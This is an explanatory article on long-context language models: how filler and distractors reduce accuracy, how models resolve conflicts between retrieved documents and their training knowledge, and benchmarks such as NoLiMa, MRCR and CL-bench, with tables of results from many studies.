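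Accuracy changed less in the larger commercial models in the study. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly but lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2. All of these models are about two years old, and the large losses in the table come from small ones. The experiment shows that length alone can reduce accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how much a current leading model would lose.

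### Text that resembles what the model needs

The content of the surrounding text can matter more than its length. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem among 8,000 tokens of other such problems, either with or without worked solutions to those other problems. These are the results for the four newest of the nine models tested.

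| Model | Middle, others solved | Middle, others unsolved | End, others unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 68% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 98% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 64% | 100% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 90% | 44% | 100% |

Position and length are the same in the first two columns, so the difference between them comes from the filler. Each figure is based on only 50 problems, but the gaps are too large and too consistent to be chance. An unsolved problem looks like another request, so the models may have answered the wrong one. When the problem they were asked to solve was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

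The last column shows that the effect of distractors depends on where the problem appears, since the same filler did almost no harm when the problem came last. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end also brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual accuracy. These tests moved the question itself, which a RAG prompt normally puts at the end already. The results are a good reason to keep it there, particularly if the documents contain their own questions, such as an FAQ about leave.

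Longer inputs often contain more distractors too, which makes results on length hard to interpret. Gollapudi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to identify the right passage for questions from MS MARCO. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% with 500 passages to 16.2% with 10,000. The embedding search, which scores each passage separately and so has no long input to handle, fell similarly, from 95.5% to 20.2%. The full collection had 24 close but wrong matches for every question. The 500-passage version was a random sample apart from the right answers, so it included none of the close matches for a typical question. Most of Gemini's loss may therefore come from the added close matches rather than the length.

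### When the question and the answer share no words

Distractors are especially harmful if the right text doesn't stand out. In a test called NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", one sentence is hidden in irrelevant text, and the model has to answer a question that shares no important words with that sentence. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering it requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

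*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on a question-answering task from RULER. RULER is a set of long-input tests in which the question and the right passage normally do share words.

| Input length | Qwen2.5 7B, RULER | Qwen2.5 7B, NoLiMa | Qwen3 4B, RULER | Qwen3 4B, NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
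| 4,000 tokens | 86.4% | 36.7% | 85.2% | 30.6% |
| 8,000 tokens | 82.4% | 32.9% | 80.0% | 19.4% |
| 16,000 tokens | 80.8% | 27.2% | 77.0% | 10.3% |
| 32,000 tokens | 77.0% | 17.2% | 75.4% | 4.0% |

On RULER, the two models lost about a tenth of their accuracy between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, one lost more than half of its accuracy and the other lost nearly all of it. The tests differ in other ways, so shared words can't explain the whole difference, but the results fit the dilution formula. Without matching words, the right token presumably scores higher than the other tokens by a smaller margin, and a small margin disappears sooner as the input grows.

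### Tests of long inputs

The usual test of how well a model uses a long context, "needle in a haystack", plants one sentence in a long document and asks the model to retrieve it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the evidence is a single sentence, which is easy to spot because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that the task resembles little that people actually do. A good score can be very misleading. Gollapudi and colleagues tested MSA-4B, a model built for very long inputs whose developers report nearly perfect results on such a test. On MS MARCO with 10,000 passages, the model found the right passage only 16% of the time.

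Other benchmarks are more demanding. Some of RULER's 13 tasks require a model to follow a chain of references or combine facts from several places. In OpenAI-MRCR, a long conversation contains the same request several times, such as "write a poem about tapirs", and the model must reproduce a particular response, such as the second poem. *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard by Mai and Attia, combines OpenAI-MRCR with two RULER tasks and two tasks about whole novels. The novels' main characters are renamed so that models can't rely on what they learned about the books in training. The leaderboard tests all models under the same conditions, but it uses only 100 examples per task and inputs of about 128,000 tokens, well below current models' input limits.

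Scores on the version of MRCR with eight identical requests rose quickly in 2026. In results that Anthropic released early in the year for inputs of a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.9%, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The best models can now find and copy text from almost anywhere in a very long input.

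Models are less reliable when they have to combine many pieces of information. In GraphWalks, the prompt is filled with a list of connections between points, and the model has to trace paths through them. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5's score for finding points by following connections outwards step by step fell from 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. It still scored 97.5 at a million tokens on the simpler task of finding which points lead directly to a given one. A question that depends on one clause in a contract is closer to MRCR, while checking a set of contracts for contradictions is closer to the harder GraphWalks task.

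### Supplying less text

The obvious remedy is to supply fewer passages. Liu and colleagues found that going from 20 retrieved passages to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude 1.3, while making each query more expensive. This advice applies less to newer models, since most of those that Cao and colleagues tested kept improving up to 100 passages. Supplying fewer passages also makes the answer depend more on the search. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which tests RAG with NoLiMa-style questions on texts of up to a million characters, concludes that RAG is limited by what the search finds rather than by how well the model reads it.

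Compression keeps all the passages but shortens them. LLMLingua-2, a widely used tool, deletes words that a small model classifies as dispensable. In the tests on Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered average accuracy on RULER from 79.6% to 51.0% and on NoLiMa from 28.5% to 19.7%. The tool doesn't use the question when selecting words to delete, so it can easily remove the one word that matters, such as the "20" in "20 weeks". These results come from a paper that promotes a rival method, which adjusts the model's position encoding according to the question. That method raised the NoLiMa average to 46.1%, but it requires access to the model's internals.

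Having the model itself pick out the relevant text has worked better. Du and colleagues first asked the model to recite the relevant facts from the long input, then gave it only those facts and the question in a new prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on RULER because it had less room to improve. The second prompt is short and adds little cost, but the model still has to process the full input once, and any necessary fact it fails to recite will be missing from the second prompt. Reasoning models may get some of the same benefit automatically, since they can copy the relevant passage into their reasoning and work from the copy.

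### Reading in parts

A model can also read a long text in pieces. A bundle of 900,000 tokens costs $18 as a single GPT-6 Astra prompt, at the doubled rate for long inputs. As 18 prompts of 50,000 tokens each, it costs $9, not counting output, and each attention operation makes one-eighteenth as many comparisons in total. But no single prompt contains everything. If the old leave policy is in the third part and the notice that cancels it is in the fifteenth, the model can connect them only if its notes on the third part mention the old policy.

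MemWalker, which Tang and colleagues describe, builds a tree of summaries, as RAPTOR does, but the model moves through it step by step, opening only the branches that seem relevant. The model reads less text this way, but if a summary leaves out a topic such as parental leave, a model looking for that topic will open the wrong branch.

Agents that work for hours face the same problem with their own history. When the context fills up, the software usually replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted repair to a program failed. In Codex, its coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can therefore keep notes that carry over when the context fills and search the earlier text for anything the notes missed. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 also uses its own notes to improve its work on tasks that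 run to millions of tokens. A model with searchable history can recover a detail missing from its notes, but it has to identify that it needs the detail and then find it, as with any other document in a RAG system.

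## What models do when supplied text contradicts what they learned in training

Even when a short prompt contains the right passage, a model can answer wrongly if it learned something different in training. Suppose the only document in the prompt is the new leave policy, which gives 20 weeks, but the model learned 16 in training. It should follow the document. If someone asks for the capital of Poland and a misprint in the only document gives it as London, the model should instead rely on what it learned. Both cases are knowledge conflicts, and nothing in the prompt shows whether the model should follow the document or its training.

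Take the conflicts in which either the text or the model's parametric knowledge is right. Let t be the share in which the text is right, a the share of those in which the model follows it, and b the share of the other conflicts in which the model follows the text although it is false. The model's accuracy is then

t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − b)

A model that follows the supplied text in 70% of conflicts, whether the text is right or wrong, scores 66% if the text is right nine times out of ten and 50% if it is right half the time. Making the model follow all text more often helps only if the text is right more than half the time. That is very likely true of a company's own policies, but less certain of web pages on a disputed subject. To improve regardless of how often the text is right, the model has to widen the gap between how often it follows correct text and how often it follows incorrect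 text, which requires telling the two apart.

Most experiments supply false text, so they measure only how often a model follows text that is wrong. A high rate looks like gullibility, but the same tendency also makes the model follow text that is correct, which researchers who supply true updates count as faithfulness.

### Swapped names and coherent passages

Longpre and colleagues, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), swapped the names in passages that answered a question and found that models often ignored the changed passage and gave the answer they had memorised. Jian Xie and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), using false passages that a language model had written from scratch. The models they tested tended to accept such passages as long as they were coherent and convincing.

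The passages themselves may explain much of the difference. If someone replaces "Warsaw" with "London" in an article about Poland, the rest of the article still describes Warsaw. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested the effect of coherence on 31 open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3 and Ministral-3. In their basic prompt, they say that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital. Replacing that statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates the same false claim made every model more likely to follow the text, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.

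With the bare statement, the models gave the memorised answer 58% of the time for official languages, 30% for capitals and only 7% for company headquarters. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Wei and colleagues had found that larger models followed prompts with reversed labels more often, but those prompts contained dozens of consistent examples instead of one contradictory sentence. Small models had also memorised fewer of the answers. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name a single book author in the test even without a conflict, so when they repeated the false author in the prompt, they had no memorised answer to give instead.

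Further training had opposite effects in different models. The instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3 gave the memorised capital 41 percentage points more often than the base versions, while further training made Qwen3 give it 10 points less often. The wording of the question could have a larger effect than further training. Starting the last line of the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of using the question-and-answer format changed how often Qwen3 14B gave the memorised capital by 95 points. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the text from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B but lowered it by up to 39 points in Ministral-3.

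Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a model does not consistently favor either the supplied text or what it learned in training. That seems right for prompts as bare as these. A statement with no source, date or explanation gives the model little basis for accepting or rejecting it, so small details of the prompt can determine the answer. Real documents usually include more of this information.

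### Too much trust in text, or too much in memory?

In *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, Barak Or (2026) argues that large models rely too much on what they learned in training. To test this, Or replaced the answer in a correct passage with a made-up name and told the models to answer strictly from the passage. By Or's count, GPT-4o mini overrode the passage in 47.1% of conflicts, Qwen2.5 72B in 42.5% and Qwen2.5 7B in 33.1%.

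The count overstates how often memory overrode the passage, because it includes every case in which the original answer kept an average probability above 5% per token. A model that gave the made-up name 90% and the original 6% would count as overriding the passage. The rise from the 7-billion-parameter version to the 72-billion one agrees with the effect of size that Fouilhé and colleagues found, but the percentages don't show how often a user would have seen the memorised answer.

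*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) found that models trusted supplied text too much. Without documents, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 100 questions about common misconceptions, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then gave the models three passages per question, asked them to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted, and counted how many of their earlier correct answers they no longer gave.

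| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o: correct answers lost | Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 38% | 42% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 42% | 48% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 46% | 58% |
| Three false | 57% | 56% |

The first row is odd, because Wikipedia passages should not have misled the models. Yigit-Sert also rated how assertively the models worded each wrong answer, from 0 to 2, and these ratings suggest what happened. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia. Since the maximum is 2, its wrong answers in the first row averaged at most 0.4, so it must have hedged in most of them. Many were probably replies that the passages didn't settle the question, which counted as errors. No one had checked that the Wikipedia passages did settle it. In the last row, the wrong answers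 were mostly assertive, so the models did adopt false claims there. For example, one answered that a pen is more useful than a sword in a physical fight.

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Even Or's highest figure for how often a model answers from memory is below half, and it is inflated. When researchers construct the conflict, most models follow the false text more often than not. How often depends on the model, the prompt and the text. Or's passages, like Longpre's, each contained one name that did not belong. A language model wrote Yigit-Sert's passages, with instructions to make them subtly false and similar in style to Wikipedia.

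### Whether the user learns of the conflict

A model that follows a false document does less harm if it also mentions that the document contradicts what it learned. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. From 150 advanced exam questions in psychology, economics and health, they kept the 86 that allowed a plausible false claim and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time on its own. For each question, a language model wrote a LinkedIn post, an encyclopaedia-style article with references and a formal paper, all presenting the same wrong answer as established fact.

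One question concerns a young man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The right next step is to drain fluid from the sac around the heart, but the false documents recommend draining the space around the lungs. The user wants to use the document to expand personal study notes in the low-stakes version, and to update an emergency department's protocol in the high-stakes version.

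Before these open tasks, Luo and colleagues ran a smaller multiple-choice test. It used their own material in the article format and two older collections, ConflictQA (by Jian Xie and colleagues) and FaithEval. The models usually chose the false answer on the new questions and on ConflictQA, but they mostly resisted FaithEval, whose claims are openly counterfactual. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the correct answer most often.

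Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. The psychology documents misled the models most, and the models flagged them least. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Chat services often hide the reasoning, so the user would see a wrong answer with no warning. Claude flagged the conflict far more often in its explanation than in its reasoning.

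In all five models, responses that flagged the conflict were more likely to give the correct answer. This doesn't show that making a model flag conflicts would make it more accurate, since a model that is surer of a fact should be more likely both to flag the conflict and to answer correctly. Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged the conflict and still chose the false answer.

On the open tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the other four models. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim, which is arguably more useful to someone writing a protocol. Only these two models were less willing to do the task when the stakes were high. None of the five became consistently more careful as the subject grew riskier, the document looked more credible and the stakes rose. All five got worse at distinguishing the document's claims from their own as the format became more formal.

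The models flagged nearly all the documents that they had collectively rated least plausible, but only about a quarter of those they had rated most plausible. Luo and colleagues conclude that models mainly flag the errors that a user would also catch. The comparison is partly circular, because the same five models did the rating and the top score meant that a document agreed with established knowledge. A model that rates a false document as true has no conflict to flag. Worryingly, these models had answered the underlying questions correctly before they saw any document.

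More flagging could also mean more false alarms. When Luo and colleagues supplied documents based on the correct answers, the models occasionally flagged a conflict that wasn't there. Still, a sentence such as "The policy gives 20 weeks, although older sources gave 16" takes the employee only a few seconds to read and makes either kind of error much easier to catch. The tests used no system prompt, so it is unknown how much a standing instruction to report conflicts would help.

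### Reasoning about altered facts

A conflict can lead to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't repeat what it memorised. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. The replacements followed rules that kept the text consistent, such as keeping events in order and making parts add up to their totals. Only the names and figures in the questions changed, so answering them required the same reasoning.

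All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answer changed with the replacements, they lost between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall accuracy, but it fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which is 1.78 times as many errors. More reasoning did not help much. GPT-OSS 20B had a gap of 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at its highest.

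Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the real-world answer, so reciting real-world facts instead of reading the text can explain few of the errors. Familiar material apparently makes the reasoning itself easier, but nobody has yet identified how.

A fully invented text conflicts little with what a model has memorised, because an invented person has no memorised birth date. Tighidet and colleagues therefore also tested texts in which they replaced only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced too. Texts that mix familiar names with unfamiliar facts are the hardest for models and also the most common in practice, since an updated policy or company report keeps most of its old content.

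### Conflicts in real search results

These experiments all use text that researchers wrote or altered. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) instead examines what a search returns. Its dataset, DRUID, contains 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, each with up to five passages from the fact-checkers' summaries and from Google and Bing results. Annotators judged whether each of the 5,490 passages was relevant to its claim and whether it supported or contradicted that claim.

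Half of the real passages took no clear side or lacked enough information to settle the claim. Artificial datasets are designed so that every passage settles it. CounterFact, a popular dataset made from templates, is also designed to contradict the model, and 97% of its supporting passages conflicted with what Llama 3.1 8B answered on its own. Such conflicts were much less common in the real passages.

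Artificial passages also push models away from the answer the passage supports more often than real passages do. Hagström and colleagues rarely saw this with real passages. They also found that no single property of a passage, such as length or difficulty, strongly predicted whether a model would use it. A designer who tunes a RAG system on passages with swapped names may therefore be working on a rare problem and overlooking passages that are on topic but don't answer the question, which are common.

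However, the claims that fact-checkers investigate are an unusual sample. A document store with years of superseded policies could easily contain more conflicts than the open web, particularly if the old versions were once public and so were included in the model's training data.

### Documents that disagree with each other

A search can also return passages that contradict one another. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) paired disputed yes-or-no questions with web pages on both sides. According to a summary by Hagström and colleagues, models favoured text that resembled the question, and references to outside sources, which may persuade a human reader, seemed to make no difference.

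Naphade (2026) studied larger groups of documents in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, using 1,635 disputed questions with about nine web paragraphs for each. In one experiment, Naphade gave the model up to ten paragraphs that all opposed its initial answer. These were either different paragraphs or rewordings of a single one.

| Model | Changed its answer: different paragraphs | Changed its answer: one paragraph reworded |
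|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

By the Bayesian account, this is backwards. If each document doubles the odds of an answer, five independent documents multiply them by 32, but five rewordings of the same document should only double them. Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect in psychology, where people rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly.

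The quality of the paragraphs may explain part of this result. An automatic rating put three quarters of the web paragraphs in the weakest of three classes, and one of the published examples, on diamond mining, is just a bibliography entry. An OpenAI model wrote the rewordings, which presumably all stated an argument clearly. Having the same model rewrite the different web paragraphs too would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of clarity.

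Repetition is common in real collections. The old leave policy may remain in a handbook, an FAQ and two slide decks, while the new one is in a single file. Removing near-duplicates before they reach the prompt takes little work, and it also makes it harder to plant a claim by repeating it. When Naphade's prompts already contained one paragraph on each side, the models changed their answers less readily, and in Llama 3.1 70B different paragraphs then had more effect than repeated ones. Order had a small effect, with the same model 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the paragraph supporting it came first.

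The models Naphade tested detected contradictions between documents about 90% of the time, whereas those tested by Luo and colleagues detected contradictions between a document and their training about a third of the time. A model can detect a contradiction between documents by comparing statements in its context, but to detect one between a document and its weights, it must also produce its own answer, which the prompt doesn't ask for. Naphade also asked the models which side each document supported, whereas Luo and colleagues checked whether the models would mention the conflict unprompted.

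Models were much worse at identifying which document had influenced their answers. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B removing which document would change its answer most, then removed each one in turn to check. The model named the right document for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine documents.

### Memory heads and context heads

A network can represent both answers at once. In the prompt about Poland, the feed-forward layers, which seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge, add facts about the country to the vector for "Poland". One attention head may carry that information to the end of the prompt, making "Warsaw" more likely, while another may copy "London" from the text, as an induction head would. Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that some heads promote the memorised answer and others the answer in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues measured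 the probabilities of the two answers after each layer and found that one becomes clearly more probable only in the second half of the network.

Switching off the memory heads, as these findings suggest, may not reliably make a model follow the supplied text. The researchers who built the ParaConflict test in 2025 found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly. The effect of changing several heads together also isn't reliably the sum of their individual effects.

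The attention formula suggests why this can happen. A head computes its attention shares anew for every prompt, so it has no fixed target. If a head scores "Poland" at 3 and "London" at 2, the softmax gives them 73% and 27%, and the head mostly passes on memorised information. If a longer passage about London raises the second score to 4, the shares reverse, and the same head mostly passes on information from the text. "Memory head" therefore describes what a head did on one set of prompts. This explanation is possible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the switches in ParaConflict.

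*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared activity in the feed-forward layers when the model's memory was right and the passage wrong with activity when the reverse was true. In Qwen3 8B, about 58% of the neurons in the late layers responded differently in the two cases, against 0.1% in the early layers. The network may therefore contain some information about which source to trust before it answers. But the study's "wrong" passages were search results that resembled the question and lacked the model's answer. Many of these probably did not contradict the model's memory, so the neurons may only have responded to whether the passage answered the question.

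### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which source to prefer. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models one of three instructions: use only the supplied text and otherwise reply "I don't know"; use the text first and memory second; or use memory first.

Instructing a model to use only the supplied text raised accuracy by up to 23 points when the text differed from what the model had learned in training, but lowered it by up to 17 points when the search had returned ideal results. The effect also depended on the model family. When the text and training conflicted, the instruction raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by nearly 20 points but lowered Llama 3.1's by up to 10.

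Wu and colleagues scored a model as correct if it followed its instructions, so under the strict instruction, repeating a false document counted as success. In the notation above, the instruction is meant to raise a and b together. If it adds 20 points to each, accuracy rises by 16 points when the text is right in nine conflicts out of ten, and falls by 8 points when it is right in three out of ten. That risk is acceptable for an assistant that answers only from official policies, but probably not for a general web search tool.

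### Changing the probabilities

Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, increases the influence of the text without relying on the model to obey an instruction. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the supplied text and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

p(y) ∝ p_θ(y | x, c) × [p_θ(y | x, c) / p_θ(y | x)]^α

The fraction is above 1 for tokens that the text made more probable and below 1 for the others. With α = 0 the model's probabilities don't change, and larger values of α give the text more weight. The table uses α = 0.5 and made-up numbers in the first two columns, with all other answers grouped as a single answer.

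| Answer | Without the policy | With the policy | After context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| 20 weeks | 10% | 40% | 61% |
| Anything else | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The policy made "20" four times as probable, but "16" was still more probable. The formula reverses that order. It would do the same for "26" if the policy contained that typing error, because the formula does not account for whether the text is true. The method also doubles the number of model runs and requires access to the model's next-token probabilities.

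Li and colleagues describe two refinements. AdaCAD adjusts the strength of the contrast to match the degree of conflict, and CoCoA adjusts it token by token. Varying the strength avoids distorting answers where text and memory agree. But a false document can conflict with memory as strongly as a true update does, so the size of the conflict alone doesn't show which source is better.

Such interventions can also hurt models that already use supplied text well. Li and colleagues compared their own method with CK-PLUG, a tool that changes token probabilities. In their tests, CK-PLUG raised Qwen3 1.7B's average score from 56.0 to 63.1 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 75.1 to 69.5.

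### Training a model to choose

SPARK, the method of Li and colleagues, tries to widen the gap between a and b. It leaves the model's own weights alone and adds an adjustable gate to every feed-forward layer:

g = 2 × sigmoid(w·h + u)

new h = h + g × FFN(h)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer for the current token, FFN(h) is what the layer would normally add to it (leaving out a rescaling step), and w and u are the only numbers that training changes. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so g lies between 0 and 2. At the start of training g is 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Lowering g reduces the contribution of the stored knowledge, and raising it amplifies that contribution. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gates add about 131,000 numbers, or 0.0016% of the model.

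Li and colleagues trained the gates with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Search-R1 also used. In about half of the training cases the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right, and in the other half the reverse was true. The main reward, which they call a faithfulness reward, is given for the correct answer, even when that answer differs from the passage. The table gives Qwen3 8B's average score on six sets of questions, measured by word overlap with the reference answer.

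| Case | Without SPARK | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right, passage wrong | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Memory wrong, passage right | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Both right | 84.8 | 85.5 |

The model was misled less by bad passages and used good ones as well as before, which is what a good remedy should achieve. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3 1.7B's MMLU score by 5.1 points, compared with 1.2 for SPARK. On ConFiQA, a set of conflict questions that neither method had trained on, fine-tuning cut the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 18–27% to 8–13%, while SPARK raised it slightly.

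The gain in the first row may be better evidence about irrelevant passages than about false ones, because the test passages were selected the same way as the training passages. The gates also separate the two kinds of conflict only roughly. When Li and colleagues used the gate values alone to tell which source was right, they ranked a random pair of cases correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

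Outdated knowledge is a harder case for this kind of training. SPARK learns to rely on memory when the model's usual answer matches the dataset's reference answer. But an answer the model gives consistently can still be out of date, which is also a problem for Rowen's check for whether to search. The model's internal vectors can't reflect a policy change a company made after training ended, so evidence of the change has to come from the context, such as a date on the document.

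## Whether models can learn new material from the prompt and apply it

One sentence of the new policy answers the question "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" Suppose the policy also reduces leave for part-time staff and lets two parents share it, and an employee who works three days a week asks how much is left after a partner at the same company has taken six weeks. No single sentence answers that question. The model has to work out which rules apply and in what order, and copying text, which induction heads do well, is only part of that task. Parametric knowledge won't help much either if the rules are unlike anything in the model's training.

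### One grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so models learn almost nothing about it in training. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, gave models a word list, some translated sentences and material from a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, then asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The best results were about 45 out of 100 into English and 46 into Kalamang on chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with a reference translation. A person who had learned from the same material scored about 52 and 57. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as a human learner.

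*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) found that when a language model was given a grammar book, nearly all of the improvement in translation came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations. The paper tested the two separately because an earlier result had seemed to show that a model could learn a language by reading an explanation of its grammar. Fine-tuning a conventional translation model gave results comparable to those of a language model with the grammar book.

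So the models mostly used the book as a set of demonstrations, though they may still be able to use grammatical rules. chrF gives a lot of credit for getting the words right, and following a rule about word order raises the score only a little. A summary of the language's grammatical features did help when Aycock and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical or to label the parts of words. Newer models may also learn more from the explanations. For the leave policy, the result suggests that a few worked calculations could help the assistant more than another page of careful wording.

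### CL-bench

A much broader test than translation appeared in February 2026. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University and the Chinese company Tencent, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn new material from the prompt and apply it, which they call context learning. The benchmark has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Some experts invented material, such as a fictional country's legal system with its own precedents. Others altered real material, for instance by changing a scientific definition, or used obscure and very recent sources such as new product manuals. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and the longest is 65,000, so all the material fits in the prompt and the model doesn't have to search for any of it.

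The experts also wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task, 16.6 on average, covering facts, calculations, procedure and format. GPT-5.1 judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. The ten models in the table solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The last three columns give the share of failed answers with each fault, and an answer can have several.

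| Model | Tasks solved | Ignored the context | Misused the context | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 59.7% | 65.1% | 33.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% | 36.0% |
| HY 2.0 (Tencent) | 17.2% | 60.3% | 65.6% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
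| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 65.1% | 64.3% | 39.6% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

The better models overlooked less of the material, but when they used it, they misapplied it about as often as the weaker ones. More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% at its lowest setting to 23.7% at its highest.

GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks when the contexts were removed, so nearly every task needs something from its context. The model may already have known some of what the contexts contained, since one missing fact is enough to fail a task.

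Models did better on tasks that mainly required finding and applying a rule than on tasks that required more reasoning. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on regulations and legal provisions, where the material resembles a reference manual and the model has to find the right provision and apply it. Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points lower on legal advice, which also requires identifying the relevant parties and weighing evidence. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on invented mathematical systems. On average, models solved 11.8% of the tasks that required discovering a pattern in data or reasoning within a simulated environment.

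Models also did worse with longer contexts, even though these inputs are short by current standards. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% of those with contexts above 32,000. Longer manuals usually contain more rules, so these results don't isolate the effect of length.

In one task, the model is given documentation for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The user tells it to send drone D-998 to Sector 4 with hazardous goods in gusting wind, using a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model is supposed to refuse and write a safe alternative using only documented commands. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria and scored zero. The model could look up whether a command appeared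 in the documentation, but it failed to combine the documented commands into a procedure.

### What the all-or-nothing score does to the figures

If a model meets each criterion with the same probability, independently of the others, it needs to meet almost 92% of the criteria to solve 23.7% of tasks with 16.6 criteria each, because 0.917^16.6 is about 0.237. Under these assumptions, GPT-5.1 met nearly all the criteria, and its score was low because a task counts as solved only when every criterion is met.

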